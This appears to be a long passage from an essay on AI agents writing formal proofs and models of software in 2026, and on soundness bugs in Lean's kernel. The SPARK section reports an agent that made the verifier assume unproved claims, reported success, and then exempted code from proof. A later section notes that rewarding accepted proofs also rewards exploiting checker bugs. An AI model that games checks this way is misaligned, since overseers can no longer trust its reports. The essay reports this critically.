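CBMC analyses the C code itself, but for a large distributed system, people usually write a separate model in a language such as TLA+, which describes the system by its variables and the steps that can change them. The model checker TLC then searches the states the model can reach for one that violates a stated property. Experts used to take months to write a model of a real system, and they then had to keep it up to date as the code changed.

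*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI coding agents do this work. The agents read a program's code, documentation and bug reports, infer the properties it should have, and write a TLA+ model. They add code that records what the program does, run the program, and check that the model allows every recorded run. If it doesn't, they correct the model or the recording code. When TLC finds that the model violates a property, the agents try to reproduce the violation in the real program.

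Under the Raft protocol, a server may report an entry as committed only when a majority of servers have it in durable storage. MongoDB's replication follows Raft but can be configured to report an entry once a majority have it in memory, which is faster. Checking MongoDB against Raft's property would flag behavior that its developers had deliberately allowed. Specula's agents found the change in the project's history and inferred a weaker property.

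Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, all of which they reproduced in the code. They had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Reproducing a violation proves that the program can behave that way, but the behaviour is a bug only if the inferred property was one the developers wanted. The developers have not yet had a chance to judge the 160 unreported cases.

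These are impressive results, but Cheng and colleagues' method does not prove that any of the 48 systems is now free of bugs. Let C be the set of runs the code can produce, M the runs the model allows, and G the runs that satisfy the property. To prove that the code has no bugs of this kind, one must show that

C ⊆ M and M ⊆ G, so C ⊆ G.

A single run in C but outside G is enough to show that there *is* a bug. The model is needed only to find candidate runs. It can leave out most of the system or describe parts of it wrongly, because running the real program shows whether the bug exists.

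Proving the absence of bugs requires showing that every run of the code is in the model (C ⊆ M). seL4's refinement proof establishes this for a formal model of code in the C language. Specula checks only that the *recorded* runs are in M, and the code may have others that no test triggered. The check that M ⊆ G is also limited in practice. TLC explores either every state of the model or only those within a certain number of steps, and even a complete search covers only the number of servers and requests that the model includes. Cheng and colleagues also warn that an agent may weaken a property or adjust the model just to match the recorded runs. Trying to reproduce a reported bug in the code exposes any false alarm that results, but not a bug that the altered model no longer contains.

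### A restaurant's payment system

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) makes a claim about absence and states its limits unusually precisely. The program it discusses runs the till at Dubray's own restaurant, and its record of whether a customer has paid must match those of the card terminal and the payment company, Finix. The till cannot communicate with the terminal directly, so it checks the payment's status with Finix every two seconds.

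The TLA+ model has one order, one payment and two amounts, 10 and 5. Two amounts are enough because the program only checks whether the approved amount is less than the requested one. With one kind of failure enabled at a time, the model has between 43 and 103 states, and TLC explores all of them in less than a second. The main property forbids any state in which Finix has taken the money, the till shows the payment as declined or cancelled, and there is neither a record of the payment nor a note that would let the program find it later.

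Dubray concludes that the core protocol is correct relative to this model and the failures it was designed to handle. Adding further failures exposed seven gaps, three of which Dubray reproduced by running the program. In one scenario, a customer taps a card just as staff cancel the sale, and neither the reply to the cancellation nor the follow-up query shows the successful payment. Nearly all the gaps arose because the program could give up on a payment that might still go through and keep no record to check it later. A patch removed the gaps, but checking the patched model revealed a small defect in the patch, which needed another correction.

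The original model could not detect a double charge across two attempts to pay, because it contained only one attempt. Dubray's later model with two attempts revealed a further gap. TLC also checked only that a lost payment could still be found, not that the program would eventually find it. This is one person's study of their own system, in which Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program, the TLA+ models and the patch, though most of the findings are unfavourable to the program.

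The most serious discrepancy was outside the model. Dubray had recorded the program's behaviour using an emulator, a program that imitates Finix's replies. The code expected certain replies in a format Finix doesn't use, and the emulator had the same mistake, so the two matched. With the real service, a series of recovery steps could never run. Dubray discovered this by sending a single request to Finix's test system.

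## Programs proved by AI agents in 2026

The AI agents in the Specula project wrote models of programs. In 2026, agents also wrote proofs about programs themselves, at a fraction of the usual cost. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculated that proving seL4 took about half a person-day for each line of C, and argued that for most software such a proof costs more than the bugs it would prevent. An agent can lower the cost because the proof assistant checks every step, so the agent does not have to be reliable. It writes a proof, runs the proof assistant, reads the error messages and tries again until the proof is accepted.

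### lean-zip

lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, and proved theorems about it without human help. According to one of the main theorems, for any data d smaller than 2^30 bytes (one gigabyte) and any compression level,

decompress(compress(d, level)) = d

In words, compressing data and then decompressing the result always gives back the original.

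This theorem covers far more inputs than anyone could test, but `compress` and `decompress` would satisfy it even if both returned their input unchanged. By itself, it therefore does not imply that the compressed data is smaller, or that it follows the zlib format so that other programs can read it. It also sets no limit on time or memory, and no condition on what `decompress` does with data that `compress` did not produce, such as a file made by an attacker.

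*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by Kiran Gopinathan, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Gopinathan gave the code to an agent running Claude, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified. Overnight the agent set up 16 fuzzers, which ran the program 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. It also made 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two faults elsewhere.

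Both faults involved lean-zip's archive reader, the part that opens ZIP files. The agents had proved nothing about this part. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed data. The archive reader passed this number to Lean's file-reading function without comparing it with the real size of the file.

The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program while it runs. To make room for n bytes of data, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory, because each array also needs some bookkeeping information. A 64-bit computer cannot represent a size above 2^64 − 1. If n has that value, the sum is

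24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23,

which wraps round to 23. The runtime then requests 23 bytes and reads the file as if it had room for 2^64 − 1, so it writes data outside the memory it asked for. A ZIP file of 156 bytes was enough to trigger this. It is the same kind of mistake as the overflow in Java's binary search, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time (April 2026). All proofs about running Lean programs assume that the runtime is correct.

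The other fault made lean-zip crash without an overflow, because it requested more memory than the computer had. This happened if the file's stated size was several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The ordinary `unzip` program checks the stated size before requesting memory.

The experiment found no memory errors in the verified code, but it doesn't show how much the proofs contributed to that result. Lean manages memory itself and prevents most such errors even in unproved programs. In an assessment made without information about the proofs, Claude attributed the result to Lean's type system. To measure the proofs' effect, researchers would need to compare the code with an unproved Lean program or look for wrong output instead of crashes.

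### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

lean-zip's agents wrote a new program in a language suited to proof. Most of the software that people depend on already exists, and much of it is in C. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in program verification, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

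The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Before anyone can fuzz a library, somebody has to write an entry point, a short program that takes any sequence of bytes and passes it to the library, for instance as an image to decode. Claude turned 239 of these entry points into formal specifications. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property, it is roughly this:

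For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny share of them.

The proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of Linux. Each program must be single-threaded (it does one thing at a time) and statically linked (its file contains all the library code it uses). Because the proofs are about machine code, nobody has to trust the C compiler. But most phones and laptops have other kinds of processors, which run machine code that these proofs do not cover.

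The property is also much weaker than correctness. An image decoder that returned a black rectangle for every file would satisfy it. This weakness probably made so large a project feasible. "Does not crash" means the same thing for every library, so nobody had to define what each of the 123 libraries should compute, and the existing fuzz tests already determined which functions to examine.

Even so, attempting the proofs exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report on the project, lists several. In one library, a counter could fall below zero during decompression and cause the program to write outside its memory. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, conditions that ordinary fuzzing rarely creates. Another bug was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML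 files. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof in total, and Rocq checked them. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, three times as many as seL4's 2009 proof, although seL4's theorem is much stronger. Because Rocq checks the proofs, people only need to read the specifications and the models of RISC-V and Linux. Anthropic warns that verified software can still have bugs, and that the guarantees hold only for the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof.

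### Signal's protocol code

A messaging program could send every message unencrypted without crashing, so a useful proof about it has to cover secrecy. In November 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced such a proof for the code behind Signal. Agents running on Google DeepMind's Gemini models wrote the proof in Lean, using a system called AlphaProof Code.

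The proof covers two parts of Signal's protocol as implemented in libsignal, Signal's own library, compiled for Linux on 64-bit Arm processors. PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys during the conversation, so someone who steals one key can read only a limited part of it. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the theorems are about confidentiality, authentication, and protection before and after certain kinds of compromise.

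People and AI models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one. The agents also had to define what each processor instruction does and how Linux runs a program. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the mathematical reasoning about the protocol, and 5.3 million to connect it with the machine instructions. Libnanews also gives the total of 6.5 million, but Kohli and Chaudhuri mention "over three million" in their summary of the work, perhaps because they count something different.

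The trusted part, which specifies the protocol's properties and describes the machine, is about 26,000 lines long. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but still about three times the length of seL4's C code in 2009. The agents also picked out about one percent of the whole codebase for people to check again.

To test their specifications, the researchers put two old bugs, which Signal had fixed long before, back into a separate copy of the code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that in both cases the system proved the altered version insecure. This is a stronger result than failing to find a proof of security, which could mean only that the agents stopped before finding one. It also shows that these specifications are not vacuous in the way some of Amazon's were. However, two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers chose bugs they already knew about.

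Some descriptions overstated the result. Tom's Hardware wrote that the proof was complete, "meaning Signal is safe", and ETV Bharat's headline extended the claim to WhatsApp. The proof covers neither the Signal app around the library nor other companies' implementations of the protocol. It also assumes that the low-level cryptographic functions, such as those that encrypt a block of data, meet their specifications.

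### Security software in SPARK

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify such low-level functions, along with several protocols. The agents used SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof. Its verifier, GNATprove, turns a program and its specification into many small logical claims and gives them to automatic provers. The code is 77,700 lines long, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 claims about it.

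These claims vary a good deal in strength. For the encryption standard AES, the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions and the key-exchange function X25519, the agents proved that the code computes the right mathematical function. For all the protocols and the newer cryptography meant to resist quantum computers, they proved mainly that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside an array. The results for protocols, the subject of the Signal proof, are therefore among the weakest, and the strongest are for the kind of function that proof takes for granted.

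FrodoKEM is a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on a key, and it comes in several sizes. One step packs the bits of a message into a table of numbers, and the number of bits in each entry depends on the size. The agent's code always used two bits, which is right only for the smallest size. GNATprove accepted the code because this mistake never causes a run-time error. The code also passed the official tests for the smallest size, and only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

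Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. Strictly, the agents had not specified what FrodoKEM should compute. They had proved only that the code would not fail while running, which was true.

The other fault was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The standard derives each session key by hashing four values in this order:

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

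Here ‖ means joining values end to end. K is the secret the two sides share, H is a hash of their earlier messages, and X is a letter that identifies which key to make. The agent swapped H and X. All the proofs succeeded, and so did the opening handshake, which doesn't use these keys. But when Philipp's program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the first encrypted packet failed. Two copies of Philipp's program would have made the same mistake and communicated without errors, so only a test against somebody else's software could reveal it.

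A third problem was that the agent cheated. When it could not prove some claims about another quantum-resistant method, it inserted a command that made GNATprove assume them, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp changed the agent's instructions to forbid this, but the agent then marked many pieces of code as exempt from proof. A complete ban on exemptions would not work because some code, such as code that handles network connections, has to be exempt. Preventing this kind of cheating therefore still depends on people reading the code.

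Philipp also had to rely on an unverified compiler, which the Anthropic and Signal proofs avoid by working on machine code.

### How well language models write specifications

If an agent writes both the program and its specification, the same misunderstanding can affect both, so it matters how often language models write specifications that express what people want.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 percent of the problems in CLEVER, a collection of programming problems in Lean, according to a summary of an evaluation published on the website ScienceToStartup. CLEVER's own scoring, which compares each specification with a reference version, also accepted 81.3 percent. The gap probably exists partly because the scoring rejects good specifications that differ from the reference, and partly because "arguably valid" is a generous standard.

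Even the higher figure would be too low for a large program. If a program needed 100 specifications, and each independently had a 98.8 percent chance of being valid, the chance that all were valid would be 0.988^100, or about 30 percent. This is only a rough illustration, because real specifications are not independent and many are harder than these, but it suggests why DeepMind had experts review every specification for Signal.

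An experiment on finding bugs shows how much it helps to know which rule the code should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave the model Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four programs, which contained 21 known logic bugs in total. A logic bug breaks such a rule, often one that nobody has written down. In one method, the model tried to prove in ordinary language that the code followed the rule, then produced inputs to show where it did not. This method found all 21 bugs when the researchers supplied the rule, and 8 when the model had to work it out from the code.

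Reviewing the code without attempting a proof found 20 bugs with the rule and 11 without it. So attempting a proof gave no advantage when the model had to guess what to prove.

This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because naming the broken rule also tells the model where to look for the bug. Memory could also affect the results. When Anthropic asked its newer models about the bugs without showing them any code, they recalled at least 8 of the 10 that had been public since 2024 or earlier. But the difference between 21 and 8 is large, and it fits Mesnard and colleagues' experience of having to tell Claude which properties of the Prolog exercises mattered.

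Having somebody else write the specification, before the code is written, would make it less likely that both contain the same mistake. In Philipp's project, official test data and connections to independent programs serve a similar purpose because other people produced them.

### What the proofs cost

Three projects offer a comparison between the time an AI-assisted proof took and an estimate for the same work by hand:

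| Project | What people proved with AI | Time with AI | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Security properties of compiled code | Four weeks | "Years" for an expert team |
| FrodoKEM in SPARK | No run-time errors | About 6 hours of supervision | About six weeks for a junior developer |
| Borrow checker for the language Move | Properties of a tool that rejects unsafe uses of memory | 27 working days | 5 to 6 months |

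The Move figures come from a presentation by the Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean. If a month has about 21 working days, AI made that proof four to five times faster. Philipp calculates a ratio of 40 for FrodoKEM, or 20 after counting the time spent reviewing and preparing the agent's instructions, but says the comparison is only illustrative. FrodoKEM, an SSH prototype and a third program together took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in AI model fees.

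All the estimates in the last column come from people involved in the projects, and nobody repeated the work to check them. The figures also measure different things. The six hours for FrodoKEM are the time a person spent supervising the agent, which may have worked for much longer.

Agents that write 6.5 million lines of proof use a lot of computing, so the cost of the Signal project matters as much as the time it took. DeepMind did the work for Signal free of charge and has not disclosed the cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. The four-week figure also excludes earlier work that the researchers acknowledged had helped them. For example, the company Cryspen had already verified core parts of Signal's code for resisting quantum computers. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* explains that those proofs run again whenever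 Signal's engineers change the code.

Some of the recent savings may not come from language models. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, cites an 18-person-day proof about the checker for Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. He also quotes Son Ho, a Microsoft researcher, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

### The dispute over cheap proofs

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that these falling costs would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. Kleppmann argued that proofs are a good task for language models, because a proof checker rejects their mistakes, and that as AI writes more code, people will need an alternative to reviewing all of it. Proof checkers did accept some false proofs in 2026, however. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code, expects programmers to eventually stop reading the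 proved code, and, like Maurer in 1979, compares this to trusting a compiler.

Several companies have been founded on similar expectations. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, names &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, which all plan to verify software with Lean. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who helped found &Truth, argues that the methods recently used to solve famous problems in mathematics can be applied to software.

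Metz also explains that software may be harder than mathematics because the rules of mathematics have been settled for centuries, while every application needs its own specification, written by designers who cannot foresee everything its users will do.

People who work on these tools are often cautious about the progress so far. Yao (2026) writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code is still so expensive that companies rarely use it in production. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code was surprisingly good at individual proof steps but still needed an expert to manage the whole project. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* quotes Chaudhuri, one of the leaders of the Signal work, as saying there was "a long distance to go" before it could extend to all software.

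A more worrying objection is that easy proofs could make people too confident. Experts who spent years on a proof also spent those years thinking about the specification, and they often found mistakes in it, as the seL4 team did. If an agent can prove a program correct in an afternoon, people may have no reason to think as hard about the specification. If the agent also wrote the specification, the message "VERIFIED" that worried De Millo and colleagues could appear on a program whose intended behaviour nobody has examined.

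Philipp's project gives this objection some support, since the agent reported success after telling the verifier to assume what it could not prove. But the project also had good defences that took little effort. Testing against official data revealed the FrodoKEM mistake, and connecting to OpenSSH revealed the SSH one.

Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification but argues that writing one is far easier than writing a proof by hand. His argument is convincing when the specification is short or comes from a published standard. It is less convincing for payroll software or a restaurant's till, where deciding what the program should do is a large part of the work. Verification is therefore likely to become easier first in areas like cryptography, compression and file formats, which have written standards and test data for checking a specification.

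Proof can also find bugs that an AI review misses, so it can be useful even where the specification is incomplete. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that verifying critical parts of Monad, a blockchain, exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. The company also says that proof often leads programmers to simplify their code.

FlashProve, another Anthropic project, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. The team proved in Lean that the checking procedure is sound, but there are three versions of the system: the one in the paper, the one in Lean, and the code that runs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic does not promise that all three agree. The fast C++ checker gave the same answers as the Lean version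 on every test, but people have to compare the paper with the Lean statements by reading both.

### Repairing old proofs

Proofs need work after they are written. seL4's proofs need permanent maintenance as the kernel changes. A proof can also stop working when the program hasn't changed, because automatic provers search for proofs using rules of thumb, and a new version of the prover may use different rules and fail where the old one succeeded.

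Quentin Ochem, chief product officer of AdaCore, which develops tools for Ada and SPARK, proved the correctness of code that copies data safely between areas of memory. Ochem (2026) reports in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* that about seven years later the code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer verify it. The repair was straightforward and meant finding the failed checks, giving the prover more time, and adding intermediate statements where it was stuck. But this would have taken several days, and Ochem had put it off for years because it was hard to justify spending that time on code that already worked.

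Ochem gave an AI agent the job, the code and an old blog post about the proof. They briefly discussed the general approach before the agent started work. Ochem found this particularly effective because a person had already put a precise specification and much of the original proof's reasoning in the code, which is the hardest part for agents.

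## False proofs accepted by proof assistants in 2026

Leaving proofs to unreliable AI agents works only if the proof assistant that checks them is reliable. In the summer of 2026, people found several ways to make Lean accept proofs of false statements, most of them with AI's help.

### The proof kernel

A proof assistant is a large program, and Lean includes a compiler and many automatic procedures for finding proofs. A mistake in any of them could produce a bad proof, so the designers separated finding proofs from checking them. Lean translates whatever a person, an automatic procedure or a language model writes into a fully detailed proof in a simple internal language, and the kernel checks that proof against the rules of logic. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this arrangement as a natural fit for AI. The kernel normally rejects bad proofs caused by bugs in other procedures,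 but a bug in the kernel itself can let a false theorem through.

The kernel works by checking types. In ordinary programming, types are labels such as "integer" or "string" that stop a program from doing things like dividing by a word. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. One statement, called False, is a type that no expression should have. If the kernel skips a check and gives an expression the wrong type, somebody may be able to build an expression that the kernel accepts as a proof of False.

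One accepted proof of False makes every statement provable. Suppose somebody has proved both A and "not A". Since A holds, "A or P" holds for any statement P. But "not A" also holds, so P must be true. This argument could prove that lean-zip always returns the original data, and also that it never does.

A small kernel is also short enough for other people to reimplement independently. Besides the official C++ kernel, Lean FRO lists several others, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, tests them on files that include false proofs. One of these files, Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, supplies a wrong rule for calculating with natural numbers. A kernel should work out the right rule and check the supplied one against it. A kernel that mistakenly compares the supplied rule with itself accepts a proof of False.

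### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is about a rule for positive whole numbers. If a number is even, the rule halves it, and if it is odd, the rule multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating the rule from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Nobody has proved it or found an exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof had no missing steps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, whose experiment with lean-zip had exposed the overflow in Lean's runtime, reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they had a fix within an hour.

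The cause was a missing type check in Lean's kernel, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Lean lets users define data types that contain other data types, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. To process a definition like this, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. If a type had a parameter that none of its data used, the kernel dropped that parameter from the auxiliary type without checking it. An expression with the wrong type could therefore go undetected in an unused parameter and lead to a proof of False.

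Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads source code does check these parameters. Kumar's proof bypassed that check with a metaprogram, which runs while Lean processes a file and can send definitions directly to the kernel.

nanoda did check the parameters, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a record, nanoda did not check that it named the right type of record. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in exactly the place where Lean's kernel did not look.

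Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that the two bugs were discovered so close together because models had become strong enough to find them.

### More bugs in kernels

Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug three days before Kumar published the "disproof". Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1. Only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator checks that a proof establishes exactly the statement the user wanted, without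 extra assumptions.

Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 acknowledge that the Collatz bug did affect comparator. In August, Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0 listed three more soundness bugs and a possible fourth. One of the three could also fool comparator when it was run without an external checker such as nanoda.

Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.34.0 describe three more ways to prove False, which the developers fixed in September. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported them after using the company's internal models to look for such flaws.

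The first bug was in how the kernel stored equalities. The kernel often has to test whether two expressions are equal by definition, and its test can miss some equalities. To save time, it grouped expressions it had found equal. Once it had found that a equals b and b equals c, it accepted that a equals c, even if a direct test would have missed this. The same comparison could therefore give a different result later in the check, and a specially built definition could use this inconsistency to derive a contradiction.

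The second bug involved extracting data from proofs. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so the kernel must not allow different data to be extracted from two of them. But when the kernel could not determine whether a term was a proof, it treated the term as a non-proof and allowed the extraction.

The third bug was in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object in memory. If somebody forced this 32-bit counter past its limit, it overflowed, as the sum in Java's binary search did, and Lean could free memory it was still using. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to produce a proof of False.

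In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, his Machine Logic article on the Collatz case, Paulson mentions that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. In Rocq, people using Claude found seven kernel bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé had earlier counted about one critical bug a year in Rocq, so seven is a large number even if some were less serious. Rocq also checked CompCert's proof and Claude's no-crash proofs. A kernel bug does not make any of those theorems false, but it is a good reason to check them again with a repaired version of Rocq.

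### Fermat's Last Theorem by way of a string

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a false Lean proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. The company found the trick behind the false proof while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

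Lean can calculate a result by working through the logical definitions step by step or, faster, by compiling them into machine code and running it. The two methods should always agree, but they gave different results for a function that extracts part of a string. When asked for a one-byte piece at an extremely high position, the logical definition gave the empty string, and the compiled code gave the whole original string. Trail of Bits used the text "a truly marvelous proof" as the original. Lean could then prove both that the piece was empty and that it was equal to that text, which is a contradiction. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

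The kernel worked correctly. A proof that uses the result of compiled code must assume that the code is correct, and Lean records this assumption as an extra axiom. Lean's manual explains how to list the axioms behind a theorem. Ordinary proofs use at most three standard ones, and the false proof of Fermat's theorem used a fourth. Anyone who looked at the list would have seen that the theorem depended on Lean's compiler, but the check marks in the editor did not show this.

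The developers fixed a related memory error about three hours after Trail of Bits reported the problem, and they fixed the disagreement five days after the report.

### How dangerous these bugs are

Most of the bugs required deliberately constructed input. The Lean developers write that the three September bugs matter for proofs from an untrusted source, but not for people who only check their own code. A team that spends years proving its own kernel or compiler correct is unlikely to produce such input by accident. The fixes also came quickly, and rechecking an old proof with a fixed version takes only computer time.

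However, many proofs now come from AI agents, which are untrusted. If training rewards a model whenever a checker accepts its proof, it also rewards the model for exploiting bugs in the checker. Philipp's agent had already told GNATprove to assume claims it could not prove, and exploiting a kernel bug would be a subtler way to get the same result. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said of the Collatz case that this was "going to keep happening" because AI is very good at exploiting kernel bugs, according to Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026).

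Independent kernels are the main defence. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument when false proofs are accidental. If two kernels each missed one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. The calculation no longer holds when a person or model searches for a proof that passes both, and the Collatz "disproof" did not need the same bug in both kernels.

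The results for four of the bugs in Lean were mixed:

| Bug in official Lean | What happened with other kernels |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (the Collatz case) | lean4lean had the same bug; the older nanoda accepted the proof because of a different one |
| Remembered equalities | nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| Data extracted from proofs | nanoda accepted the false proof; the developers believe lean4lean does not have the bug |
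| Overflowing reference counter | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its code for handling such data types is a translation of the official kernel's. A kernel in another programming language is therefore not necessarily independent. Still, a user who trusted a proof only if the official kernel, the latest nanoda and lean4lean all accepted it would probably have been safe from each of these four exploits. A proof that combined several bugs might have fooled all three.

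### Proofs too long to read

A person who reads a short false proof may notice something odd, but this safeguard is lost when a proof runs to millions of lines. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo and colleagues objected to program proofs because nobody would read them, and the same is now true of some mathematical proofs.

Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. The final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. About 7 percent of the lines, excluding boilerplate, are left over from failed attempts. According to Xena's *FLT*, a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, the agents followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument,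 so the mathematics was already known.

Two months after mathematicians began checking Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair. Nobody could read the Lean version in the same way. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who had led a project to formalise the theorem since 2024, compiled the code and ran the standard checks. Anthropic also used a comparator to confirm that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement, and the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

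These checks remove much of the doubt about the proof of Fermat's theorem because the theorem's statement is one line about whole numbers. A person can see that it is the right statement, so nearly all the doubt is about the checker. For the proof of Signal's protocol, people also had to review long specifications.

In November 2026 an even longer proof was checked much more thoroughly. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had developed the proof with Claude. It had about 17 million lines and, unlike the Fermat proof, was new mathematics. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it.

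Their statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), gives the reasons. Specialists had reviewed Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the proposition it proved was the one in Mathlib. Several kernels then accepted the export. Because the exported file contains no executable code, a malicious metaprogram could not interfere with the kernels. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that the check took only about 28 minutes with nanoda and little more than 3 with another checker, con-leche.

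con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. This is a stronger defence than adding another unverified kernel, because it should exclude mistakes like the missing type check in the Collatz case. The guarantee is relative to set theory. It has to rest on some such assumption, because a proof that the checker never accepts False would also show that Lean's logic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Lean cannot prove that about itself unless it is inconsistent.

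None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, was "super excited" by the result but noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for solving the problem. Its president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the rules were written before AI was used in this way.

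## Neural networks: the ACAS Xu aircraft system and after

Nobody can define a photograph of a bird as exactly as the Riemann hypothesis, which takes one sentence to state, or a compression program, which follows a published standard. This is why Wayne used birds as an example of an intention that is hard to formalise. For tasks like recognising birds, programmers use a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends mainly on many numbers called parameters. They collect examples, such as photographs labelled "bird" or "park", and run a training procedure that adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs fit most of the examples.

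The training examples take the place of a specification, but they fix the right output for only a finite number of inputs. The earlier proofs relied on the programmer's reasoning. Someone who writes a binary search knows why each line is there and can turn that reasoning into a loop invariant. Training sets a network's parameters without a programmer choosing them, so there is no such reasoning to start from.

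In other respects a basic network is simpler than an ordinary program. It has no loops or pointers, so it always terminates. It consists of layers of nodes, and each node adds up the outputs of the previous layer, weighted by parameters, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is

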